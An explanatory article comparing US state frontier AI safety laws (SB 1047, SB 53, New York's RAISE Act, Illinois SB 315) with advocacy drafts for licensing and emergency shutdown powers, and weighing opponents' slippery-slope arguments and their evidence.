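# Were modest frontier AI bills a first step toward licensing and shutdown powers? The argument and the evidence

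## What did the bills require, and what did the advocacy drafts propose?

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws that put safety duties on companies building AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. In the United States, they are mostly state bills. Lawmakers usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The California legislature passed SB 1047, the first of these bills to draw wide attention, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

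All four bills count as incremental here because they ask large developers to disclose, test or report, and none makes a developer wait for an official's permission before training or releasing a model. Opponents still fought them, partly because of where they expected them to lead. Groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI had written their own draft legislation, which had no legal force but included licences, a new federal regulator and powers to halt AI work. Opponents argued that accepting the bills would make these stronger measures more likely. This is a foot-in-the-door argument, and the further apart the bills and the advocacy drafts were, the more its supporters have to explain about how one would lead to the other.

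### Five kinds of rule

Rules for AI developers fall, roughly, into five kinds, from the least restrictive to the most.

1. Disclosure: the developer must publish information or send it to an agency. The RAISE Act, for instance, makes a large developer post a document on its website describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
2. Required testing: the developer must examine a model for particular dangers. SB 1047 would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm.
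3. Independent audit: an outside body checks whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, or whether its models meet a standard. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028.
4. Licensing, also called permitting: the developer may not train or release a model until a public authority approves. A 2024 draft from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, would have required a separate permit for each training project above a certain level of concern.
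5. Shutdown or prohibition: officials may halt training or operation, seize equipment or ban a class of systems. The Center's 2024 draft would have let the government seize model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

Licensing differs sharply from the other requirements. A developer that has to disclose, test or undergo an audit still decides when to release its model, and the state penalises it afterwards if it broke a rule. Under a licensing regime, the developer may not release the model until the agency approves. In other respects, the ranking is only approximate. A quick permit for a routine product could easily cost a company less than a thorough annual audit, and "audit" can mean either a check that a company kept its own promises or a judgement that its model is safe enough.

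Shutdown powers are also different from a shutdown capability. SB 1047 required the capability, meaning that developers had to be able to shut down their own models. Shutdown powers let officials decide whether to shut them down.

### The four bills in their final form

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was the most demanding of the four bills. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its own control. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as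 mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance each year from 2026. The bill also set know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out large computing clusters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists these rules, the shutdown duty and new liability for harms among the provisions that drew criticism.

The Attorney General would have had to go to court to enforce SB 1047, and no agency would have approved models in advance. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) gives the maximum penalty as 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, that is $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

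SB 53 is a much smaller law. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes it as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a fairly basic report with each new model. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which documents its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The codified text, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

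*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, lists the rest of SB 53's provisions. They include a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers, and civil penalties that the Attorney General pursues. The statute caps those penalties at $1 million per violation. According to Wiener's office, SB 53 creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. The release names Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors, California's term for outside groups that propose or back a bill.

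New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026, and many summaries describe the older text. National Law Review's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025), for example, gives a $100 million compute threshold and penalties of up to $30 million, neither of which is in the amended act. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties are up to $1 million for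 a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

One clause of the amended RAISE Act resembles a licensing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay a share of the running costs of the office in the Department of Financial Services that receives the statement. The statement contains administrative details: the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three points of contact. The developer must renew it every two years, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The act lists no grounds for the office to reject a statement and gives it no role in judging the model, so the requirement is a form of registration, much like registering a business before it opens.

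Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the Californian and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the act requires a public safety framework, regular summaries of risk from internal use for the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports within the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as New York's. Large developers must also keep a disclosure statement on file, according to a guide to the act by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. Unlike the other two laws, the act requires the developer to retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call a significant step beyond those laws in *Illinois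 Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act begins to apply, and that the penalties are identical to New York's.

California and New York make third-party auditing optional but require a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Testing is harder to classify as required or optional. None of the three enacted laws prescribes a test, but each requires a large developer to write down how it will assess its models for catastrophic capabilities and then to follow what it wrote. In New York, a developer violates the act if it breaks its own framework. A company whose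 framework promised only light testing would presumably comply by testing lightly, as long as it described the process in the detail the act requires.

### The Center for AI Policy's draft of 2024

The Center for AI Policy offered its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act to Congress in the spring of 2024. Its announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists permitting, hardware monitoring, civil liability reform, a dedicated federal office and emergency powers. *RTFB* (Zvi, 2024) is the most useful guide to the clauses themselves. In it, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the draft section by section and quotes its text. He sympathises with the draft's aims, which makes his objections to particular clauses more telling.

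The draft centred on a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator whom the President would appoint and the Senate confirm. It would have sorted AI systems into four tiers. A system that took fewer than 10^24 operations in its final training run started out as low-concern and faced no restrictions. That threshold is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations in the state bills. Above it, a system was medium-concern, and the developer had to register its training plan beforehand, test the system every month, and stop training if it reached 80% on any of a set of benchmarks. High-concern systems, which needed permits, were those with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier. For the last tier, extremely high-concern systems, the agency had 12 months to write a definition and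 30 months to write deployment requirements. It had to consider, among other things, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably act as intended. Nobody can supply such a proof for current systems, and Zvi reads the tier as a ban until someone can.

High-concern work required four separate permits, for hardware, training, possessing the model weights and deployment. A training permit covered one system with the features declared in the application, and adding other features required a new application. A deployment permit covered a final version of the model and a particular set of users. Applicants could use a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised tools, such as those for weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars.

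The agency would have scored applications against rubrics. The training criteria included the maximum capabilities the developer intended, its reasons for thinking them safe, a compute budget with a schedule, and precautions against the model escaping during training. The deployment criteria included evidence of alignment, a plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary, and the danger that the model could help make bioweapons or spread on its own. The applicant's resources and reputation would also have counted. Panels of three officials, whom the draft called AI Judges, would have decided within 60 days and could have attached conditions such as outside audits, penetration testing or compulsory insurance. A developer could have appealed inside the agency and then to the courts.

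Zvi worries mainly about the discretion this system would give officials. A company could meet every stated requirement and still be denied a permit, because the draft set no score that guaranteed one. He also concludes that developers could not openly release the weights of any high-concern model under rubrics like these, since nobody can monitor or recall a model that anyone may copy. The draft did not state this, and instead required officials to weigh the benefits of open-source development against the risk that a dangerous model could not be withdrawn.

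The draft would also have let the agency change the limits of its own authority by updating the statute's technical thresholds through regulation. The agency would have had to review the high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate, but Zvi points out that it had no duty to consider whether a threshold had become unnecessary. A court could weaken a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion only on clear and convincing evidence that weakening it posed no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded her authority. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can strike down an agency's rule, and the agency may not reissue one that is substantially the same. The draft's most aggressive clause would have counted a rule as different if a single material threshold or consequence changed by 20%. Zvi thought that clause should be removed.

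Section 12 provided for tracking high-performance AI chips, in effect a registration scheme. The draft gave developers a duty of care and made them strictly liable for harm, so an injured party would not have to prove negligence. The draft made an exception for good-faith error. Both private citizens and public authorities could sue, and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by saying it had failed to foresee the system's misalignment.

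Under the draft, it would have been a felony to train a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly break a permit's conditions, lie on an application or defy an emergency order. Zvi gives the sentence as 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without any permit would have been a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. None of the four state bills imposes prison terms for releasing a dangerous model.

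The emergency section went furthest, giving the government full shutdown powers. The President could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security for up to a year, or longer with Congress's consent. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Zvi accepts that some such power has to exist, arguing that a President facing an imminent disaster would act with or without a statute.

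### The 2025 successor and the Gladstone plan

A year later the Center rewrote its proposal as the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which had a narrower scope. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as those making narrow systems with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). That threshold is well above SB 1047's $100 million, but the $1 billion refers to a developer's spending and the $100 million to the cost of a single model.

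The larger change was in who evaluated safety. Under the 2024 draft, government panels evaluated each application with help from private technical experts. Under the 2025 version, the developer first went to independent private auditors, who had to certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, then reviewed the audit, could demand further safeguards, and issued the deployment permit. This was still licensing, because the developer could not deploy without the government's approval. The 2025 draft also made a favourable safety finding by the auditors a condition of release, whereas an auditor in Illinois checks whether a company complies with the act, and an unfavourable report does not by itself keep a model off the market.

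The 2025 draft kept other parts of the 2024 draft in some form. It set security and know-your-customer standards for AI data centres, defined a standard of care for liability, and kept emergency powers, adding compensation for innocent parties. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the package as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but close to the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival.

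Others also proposed a regulator of this kind. In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department had commissioned to study the security risks of advanced AI, published an action plan. The plan's fourth "line of effort" called for a federal agency to license the training and deployment of powerful models, along with a liability regime and emergency powers. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the Center's first draft as corresponding to that line of effort, but adds that the Center did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the plan. OpenAI, an AI developer, also openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS.

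### The bills and drafts side by side

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans a near-frontier model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Under New York's act, it needs a disclosure statement on file and a published framework. It can then start training without telling the state about the run, and it posts a report on its website the day it releases the model. Under the Center's 2024 draft, the model would be high-concern, and the company would need four permits: one for its computing cluster, one to train the model, one to hold the finished weights and one to release the model. The panel could refuse any of them, and at 60 days each, review could take up to 240 days if the company applied for them one after another, not counting appeals.

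| Bill or draft | Disclosure | Required testing | Independent audit | Licensing | Shutdown or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024, vetoed) | Redacted safety protocol; incident reports | Assessment for critical harm before release | Yearly, of compliance | None | No official power to order a shutdown; developer must be able to shut down its own model and may not release one that poses an unreasonable risk |
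| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Whatever the developer's own framework sets | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one | None | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended 2026) | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Whatever the developer's own framework sets | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one | None; developer must file a disclosure statement | None |
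| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours | Whatever the developer's own framework sets | Yearly from 2028, of compliance | None; developer must file a disclosure statement | None |
| Center for AI Policy draft, 2024 | Training plans in advance; hardware tracking | Monthly for medium-concern systems | Possible condition of a permit | Four permits for high-concern systems | Power to halt work, seize weights or impose a moratorium in an emergency |
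| Center for AI Policy draft, 2025 | Federal monitoring and reporting | Evaluation by private auditors | Before deployment, of safeguards | Deployment permit that rests on the audit | Emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties |

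## What exactly did opponents claim, and what evidence did they offer?

Opponents of the frontier AI bills made four different claims about where the bills would lead, and they often ran several of them together in one article:

1. The backers privately want licensing or a ban, and have written a modest bill to get started.
2. The bill's wording lets officials tighten the rules later without a new vote.
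3. Passing the bill sets a precedent and creates a constituency, meaning a group of people with a stake in further regulation.
4. Disclosure rules grow heavier by themselves, as lawsuits and paperwork pile up.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If a bill's sponsors wanted licensing, they would still have to win another vote to get it, but an ambitious agency could interpret the existing law more broadly than its sponsors ever intended.

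### Chilson's article and the Center's reply

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the argument about hidden aims at length. He read the Center for AI Policy's draft when it came out in April 2024, and Zvi quotes his reaction. Chilson called it the most authoritarian tech legislation he had read in his policy career and thought it should "SLAM the Overton window shut" (the Overton window is the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable). By early July, he had compared the draft with SB 1047 in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*.

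Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar given, and some of its members and donors have made AI catastrophe a priority. Chilson argued that radicals are unusually prominent in it. He pointed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which states that it wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. He wrote that extremists seldom write legislation that reveals how far they would go, but that the Center for AI Policy had now done so. A different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047. Chilson wrote that this bill's language was milder but that it "could have a similarly authoritarian effect", and that the "deceptively milder" wording partly explained why the state Senate had passed it.

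Chilson connected the two bills through their backers' ties to effective altruist organisations and money, which is a weak connection. The draft is excellent evidence of what the Center for AI Policy wanted, but the group wasn't hiding its aim. It had published the draft and invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it. Evidence of what the Center for AI Safety wanted would have to come from that group's own proposals.

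The article's argument relies mainly on the powers the draft would grant. According to Chilson, the agency could halt research if a model with a permit proved too capable. If the President declared an emergency, it could seize or destroy hardware, post guards at company sites, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. Anyone who bought, sold or gave away a covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. The agency would also be funded partly by the fines it imposed, which Chilson thought would give it a reason to impose more.

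On July 8, the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe (2024), called the article "deeply misleading" in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. He disputed three points, and Zvi's reading of the draft helps to check them.

Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe answered that the draft explicitly exempted weather models. Neither was quite right. The draft put weather models on its fast track and waived the application fee, a much lighter burden than Chilson implied, but only those small enough for the lowest tier would have avoided the paperwork entirely.

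Chilson also claimed that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, and replied that open-source developers would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. Zvi confirms both provisions, but neither concerns tracking. The draft's scoring criteria for model weights did include whether the developer knew its customers' real identities, and the criteria for deployment included a plan for traceability. Chilson overstated the requirement, since officials would have had to weigh all the criteria and make no automatic determinations. But he was close to right about the likely result, since Zvi also expected the criteria to rule out open weights for high-concern models.

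The third dispute was over emergency powers. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved. Zvi's reading gives a time limit for the President's emergency power but none for the administrator's. The two figures would be compatible if an order lasted two months on the administrator's authority and up to six with the President's approval. Chilson would then be wrong about who could keep the industry closed. Either way, the President could have imposed a moratorium of more than six months.

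Green-Lowe's letter did not contest the permits, the chip registry or the power to seize equipment. It also did not mention SB 1047, so it left Chilson's comparison of the two bills unanswered.

### Proposals, donors and beliefs

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, assembled a much longer list of proposals in Techdirt's *2024*, her review of that year's AI debate. Among them were these:

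- The Center for AI Policy aimed to "establish a strict licensing regime" and to clamp down on open-source models.
- A plan called *Narrow Path* asked for a 20-year pause.
- The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed stringent rules for models above 10^25 operations.
- The International Center for Future Generations wanted to prohibit open release at or above the same level.
- Gladstone AI suggested that releasing some models could be grounds for jail.
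- The Campaign for AI Safety wanted to prohibit models more capable than OpenAI's GPT-3, which dates from 2020.
- The Center for AI Safety had earlier proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a limit that would have caught Meta's Llama 2.

The last item matters most for SB 1047 because the proposal came from the bill's own co-sponsor. It supports the claim that at least one backer wanted much more than the bill contained. It also shows how much that backer had compromised, since the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was a thousand times higher than the proposal's and the bill did not ban open release. A list of proposals cannot show whether the co-sponsor saw the bill as a step toward its earlier proposal.

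The list is even weaker evidence for SB 53, because it includes none of the three organisations that Senator Wiener's office names as that bill's sponsors. Weiss-Blatt herself made a different argument. She argued that alarm about AI leads to vague bills and then to a backlash, and she treated SB 1047 as a cautionary example.

Other writers looked at funding. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published in the online outlet Pirate Wires, Dean W. Ball reported that Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety and around $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing. The housing money included $500,000 that California YIMBY had received by the time it sponsored SB 10, one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball concluded that Wiener's position on AI was unsurprising given this long relationship.

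The grants may help explain how Wiener came to know these groups and why he listened to them, but they are poor evidence of a plan for licensing. Open Philanthropy also funded housing reform, including California YIMBY, so its funding alone doesn't show that a group wanted licensing. Ball offered better evidence about who wrote the bill. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted it "in all but name", and he quoted the group's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, who explained that it set up a lobbying arm because policymakers, including Wiener, had been making inquiries. So the co-sponsor probably shaped the text a great deal, though some of the initiative seems to have come from the senator.

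Brian Chau inferred the bill's purpose from the beliefs of the Center for AI Safety. In his newsletter From the New World, he called the center an extremist organisation that thinks AI research is likely to lead to human extinction, and concluded that the bill "is designed to harm AI research itself". The belief about extinction does make stricter goals more plausible, since someone who holds it is unlikely to be content with a yearly report. But the same person might support a reporting law because it was useful on its own, or because nothing better could pass. Chau needed evidence from the bill's text to show that it was designed to do harm.

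### What the wording let officials do

Chau did make some arguments about the bill's text. When he wrote, SB 1047 had passed the Senate and would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's technology department, funded by fees on developers. He claimed that its staff could "change regulatory standards at will". He also warned that the bill would cover more companies each year, for two reasons. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a developer with a constant budget can train larger models and eventually cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill at that stage also covered models that performed as well as those above the threshold, which would include a model from a startup that had found a more efficient method.

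Amendments dealt with much of this. Will Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, counted ten major revisions and noted that legislators had removed the performance clause and added a $100 million cost threshold to the definition. After that, a startup spending $20 million on a model stayed outside the bill however cheap computing became. More companies might still have crossed both thresholds as budgets grew, but they would have faced the same duties as the companies already covered. Wider coverage would not in itself have required any developer to obtain a licence.

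Chilson went further in Reason, writing that the division would set the threshold and could attach conditions to a research proposal it disliked or "block it entirely". The final bill gave no agency the power to block a model in advance. A California State Assembly committee analysis stated that only future legislation could change the $100 million threshold, while Rinehart reported that the Government Operations Agency could designate any model costing that much as covered. Both statements can be true, because legislators fixed the dollar minimum but left officials some discretion above it. Opponents were therefore right that officials had some discretion over which models were covered, though it was narrower than Chilson described.

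Chau also overstated the risk of prison. He wrote that SB 1047 would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". His evidence was a Senate committee's estimate of what counties would spend on jailing people for perjury, a crime the bill at the time extended to developers' applications for an exemption. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer whose honest forecast turned out wrong would not have committed it.

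Rinehart argued that regulatory power could grow regardless of anyone's motives, because an "aggressive, well-intentioned agency" can push past the limits legislators had in mind. His examples were the Federal Communications Commission, which has spent two decades in and out of court over how it interprets its authority, and the Food and Drug Administration, which tried to regulate tobacco under its powers over drugs and medical devices. He conceded that recent Supreme Court decisions had curbed some of this. His examples were federal, but he thought SB 1047 gave a state government considerable power to decide what counts as safe.

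He also showed how a single word could become more demanding. SB 1047 told developers to take "reasonable care". One traditional test of reasonableness in American negligence law, the Learned Hand formula, requires a precaution whenever

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Rinehart quoted a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who had put AI catastrophe into the formula. Suppose the loss is $100 trillion, roughly the value of the world economy, and the probability is 10%. Then P × L is $10 trillion, and the law would demand any precaution that cost less. The commenter did not expect a court to face the question in that form, since after a real catastrophe nobody would be left to sue. Still, the calculation shows that the duty depends on how dangerous a court thinks AI is. If judges came to take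 the risk more seriously, developers would owe more without any legislator voting for it. The argument has far less purchase on SB 53, which creates no new liability for harm.

In the Pirate Wires article, Ball saw a similar danger for open models. SB 1047 provided for official safety guidelines, and he expected them to resemble those of the federal AI Safety Institute, which recommended measures that open-source developers cannot adopt. He thought the guidelines, combined with the new liability, would bring about "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI". He was arguing that a bill could have the effect of a ban without containing one, based on a forecast of guidelines that nobody had written yet.

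### Precedents and constituencies

The claim about precedent is closest to what people usually mean by a first step, but opponents explained it less than the other claims. The phrase "slippery slope" comes from the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), who wrote in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, a column for Semafor, that AI companies opposed SB 53 "as the first step down an onerous slippery slope". He attributed this view to companies in general and quoted none of them using those words. He also noted that one major developer, Anthropic, supported the bill.

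Some opponents of SB 1047 worried about its influence beyond California. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* warned that the state could "once again drag the entire country towards unpopular tech regulation". Ball called this a "Sacramento Effect", after how European Union rules end up governing technology worldwide. Software costs a lot to build and little to distribute, so the first sufficiently large regulator to act can set terms for everyone. Ball also quoted Gerard de Graaf, an EU official, as saying that SB 1047 and two other Californian bills, on algorithmic bias and deepfakes, would together cover 70 to 80% of the EU's AI Act.

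An effect like this spreads a rule to more places, but the rule becomes stricter only if later legislators treat the first law as a minimum and add to it. Weiss-Blatt reports in Techdirt that Hendrycks, the head of SB 1047's co-sponsor, speculated that American regulation "might pave the way for some shared international standards" which China might also accept. This backer did describe domestic regulation as a step towards something larger, but he meant international agreement, and such standards may or may not include licensing.

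Ball was more specific than most about who the constituency would be. He observed that people who draft a regulatory law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. He added that Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if SB 1047 had passed. After Pirate Wires reported on the startup, Hendrycks announced that he would divest. The mechanism is plausible, since auditors and compliance firms have a reason to favour more auditing and compliance. It is less clear that they would favour licensing, and one startup whose co-founder promised to sell his stake is little evidence.

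Some supporters of strict rules hoped for a shift in opinion. Jules Robins, who read the Center for AI Policy's draft at Zvi's request, hoped it would "at least" move the Overton window by making people more comfortable with regulation. Opponents of the state bills feared that a modest law would have the same effect, but Robins's comment isn't evidence for that because it was about an ambitious draft.

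### Paperwork and lawsuits

OpenAI gave the plainest example of the claim that small duties grow by themselves. According to Albergotti, it warned lawmakers that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, began as a simple-looking requirement and became a source of long legal battles over construction. On this account, lawsuits and delay can expand a small duty even if nobody wants licensing and no legislator votes for it.

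Other critics of SB 53 complained about paperwork without predicting that it would grow. Albergotti cites an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that European-style regulation produces "mountains of red tape" (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2025). He also quoted a line from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, "paperwork favors the powerful", meaning that large firms can afford compliance that small ones cannot.

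These complaints concern a law's immediate burdens. To turn them into a prediction about licensing, an opponent has to explain how a requirement to file reports would become a requirement to get permission. In the environmental case, part of the explanation is that lawsuits delay projects. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and New York's act bars private citizens from suing under it, so any expansion through litigation would have to happen differently.

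Thierer did mention licensing in his testimony, in a hypothetical about the past. He said America would not have come to lead the world in digital technology if 50 "State Computer Bureaus" or one "California Computer Commission" had licensed every aspect of interstate computing. He used the comparison to argue for a single national policy. He also recommended that Congress let two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money if needed. That recommendation suggests he probably did not believe that every small regulatory power grows into licensing.

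The table grades the kinds of evidence that opponents used, from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill text | Agency discretion to designate covered models, in Rinehart | Strong on what officials could do | Anyone can check it, but amendments may overtake it |
| A sponsor's own proposals | The Center for AI Safety's limit of 10^23 operations, in Techdirt | Fairly strong on aims | The sponsor still needs legislators to agree |
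| Analogy | Federal agencies that stretched their powers, in Rinehart | Moderate | It holds only if the same mechanism exists in the AI bill |
| Drafts by other groups | The Center for AI Policy's draft, in Reason | Weak on the sponsor's aims | A different organisation wrote it |
| Personal beliefs | Fear of extinction, in From the New World | Weak | The same belief fits many policies |
| Shared funders | Open Philanthropy's grants, in Ball | Weakest | Donors fund groups with different goals |

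### Officials, investors and critics with other objections

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", became the most prominent critic of state AI laws in 2025, though his statements changed over time. On the *All-In* podcast soon after SB 53 passed, he said, in MeriTalk's paraphrase, that the bill was not bad by itself, but that trouble would come when every state had its own reporting rules and startups had to track them all. He compared this unfavourably with the EU, which had at least tried to settle on one authority: "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one." This objection does not depend on a slippery slope, because 50 sets of modest rules could burden a company even if none of them became stricter.

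On October 14, Sacks accused Anthropic in a post of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was alleging a hidden commercial aim, which a company could pursue through paperwork alone. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

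By August 2026 Sacks had left the post and was attacking approval requirements directly. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his view that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and would leave models in long queues for testing and approval. By June Anthropic had already published a framework, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), alongside an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration.

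An opponent could point out that Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025 on the grounds that the bill formalised what AI companies already did, and that within a year Anthropic was asking for considerably more. This is fair evidence that support for a disclosure law can go together with support for a stricter one. It does not show that SB 53 made the stricter law more likely to pass, and Anthropic made its request in public. According to Kahn, Amodei answered that the merits of regulation depend on its content, and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that burden frontier companies and spare smaller ones.

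Investors also organised against SB 1047. The startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each gathered letters opposing the bill, signed by over a hundred startups, according to Reason. In his footnotes, Thierer cites an Andreessen Horowitz essay on the burden of compliance on small companies and another on the constitutional limits to state laws that impose heavy costs on commerce elsewhere.

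Many of SB 1047's best-known critics objected to what the bill itself would do, rather than to laws that might follow it. Reason quotes several of them. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, said the bill would cripple academic research, which depends on access to open models. Ion Stoica, who directs a computing laboratory at Berkeley, thought it would hurt innovation and make the world less safe. The entrepreneur Andrew Ng objected that it regulated the technology rather than its applications, and another researcher, Kenneth Stanley, wanted a narrower bill aimed at specific near-term harms. Rinehart's legal objections also concerned the bill itself. He argued that it probably violated the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act, and that if AI models were as dangerous as supporters feared, the federal government should regulate them.

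Some governors who worried about a patchwork of state AI laws signed such laws themselves. Thierer recounts that Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's AI act in 2024 with a statement warning that such laws could deter competition, and later endorsed a federal moratorium on them. In September 2025, Governor Hochul of New York said that having different rules in different states was not a model for inspiring innovation, but she signed the RAISE Act three months later.

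## When is a slippery-slope argument a good one?

A slippery-slope argument objects to a measure because of a later decision it may lead to. Fei-Fei Li's objection that SB 1047 would cripple academic research was of a different kind, since it would have held even if no legislature ever passed another AI law. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), an article mainly about how judges reason, the law professor Frederick Schauer distinguished the "instant case", the measure under discussion, from the "danger case", the outcome people fear. Someone who makes a slippery-slope argument concedes, at least for the moment, that the instant case is harmless in itself, but claims that permitting it will lead to the danger case or make it more likely. For the frontier AI bills, the instant case is a duty to disclose or test, and the danger case is licensing.

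A quick way to tell the two kinds of objection apart is to check how much of each still holds without the prediction. Li's objection still holds in full, but most of OpenAI's warning that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation" does not, because it was about what the law might become.

Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) extended the analysis from courts to legislatures and voters. Volokh uses the term for any situation in which a decision someone might like materially raises the probability that other people will make one they oppose. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) likewise says that one step makes the next more likely, without making it inevitable or even highly likely. An opponent of SB 53 therefore doesn't have to show that licensing is certain to follow.

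A supporter also can't win by pointing out that disclosure and licensing are different. A common reply to slippery-slope arguments is that if we can stop now, we can also stop later, but Volokh answers that the "we" may change. Other voters or later legislators may see the distinction between disclosure and licensing and still vote for licensing, even if the people who accept a disclosure law today would not.

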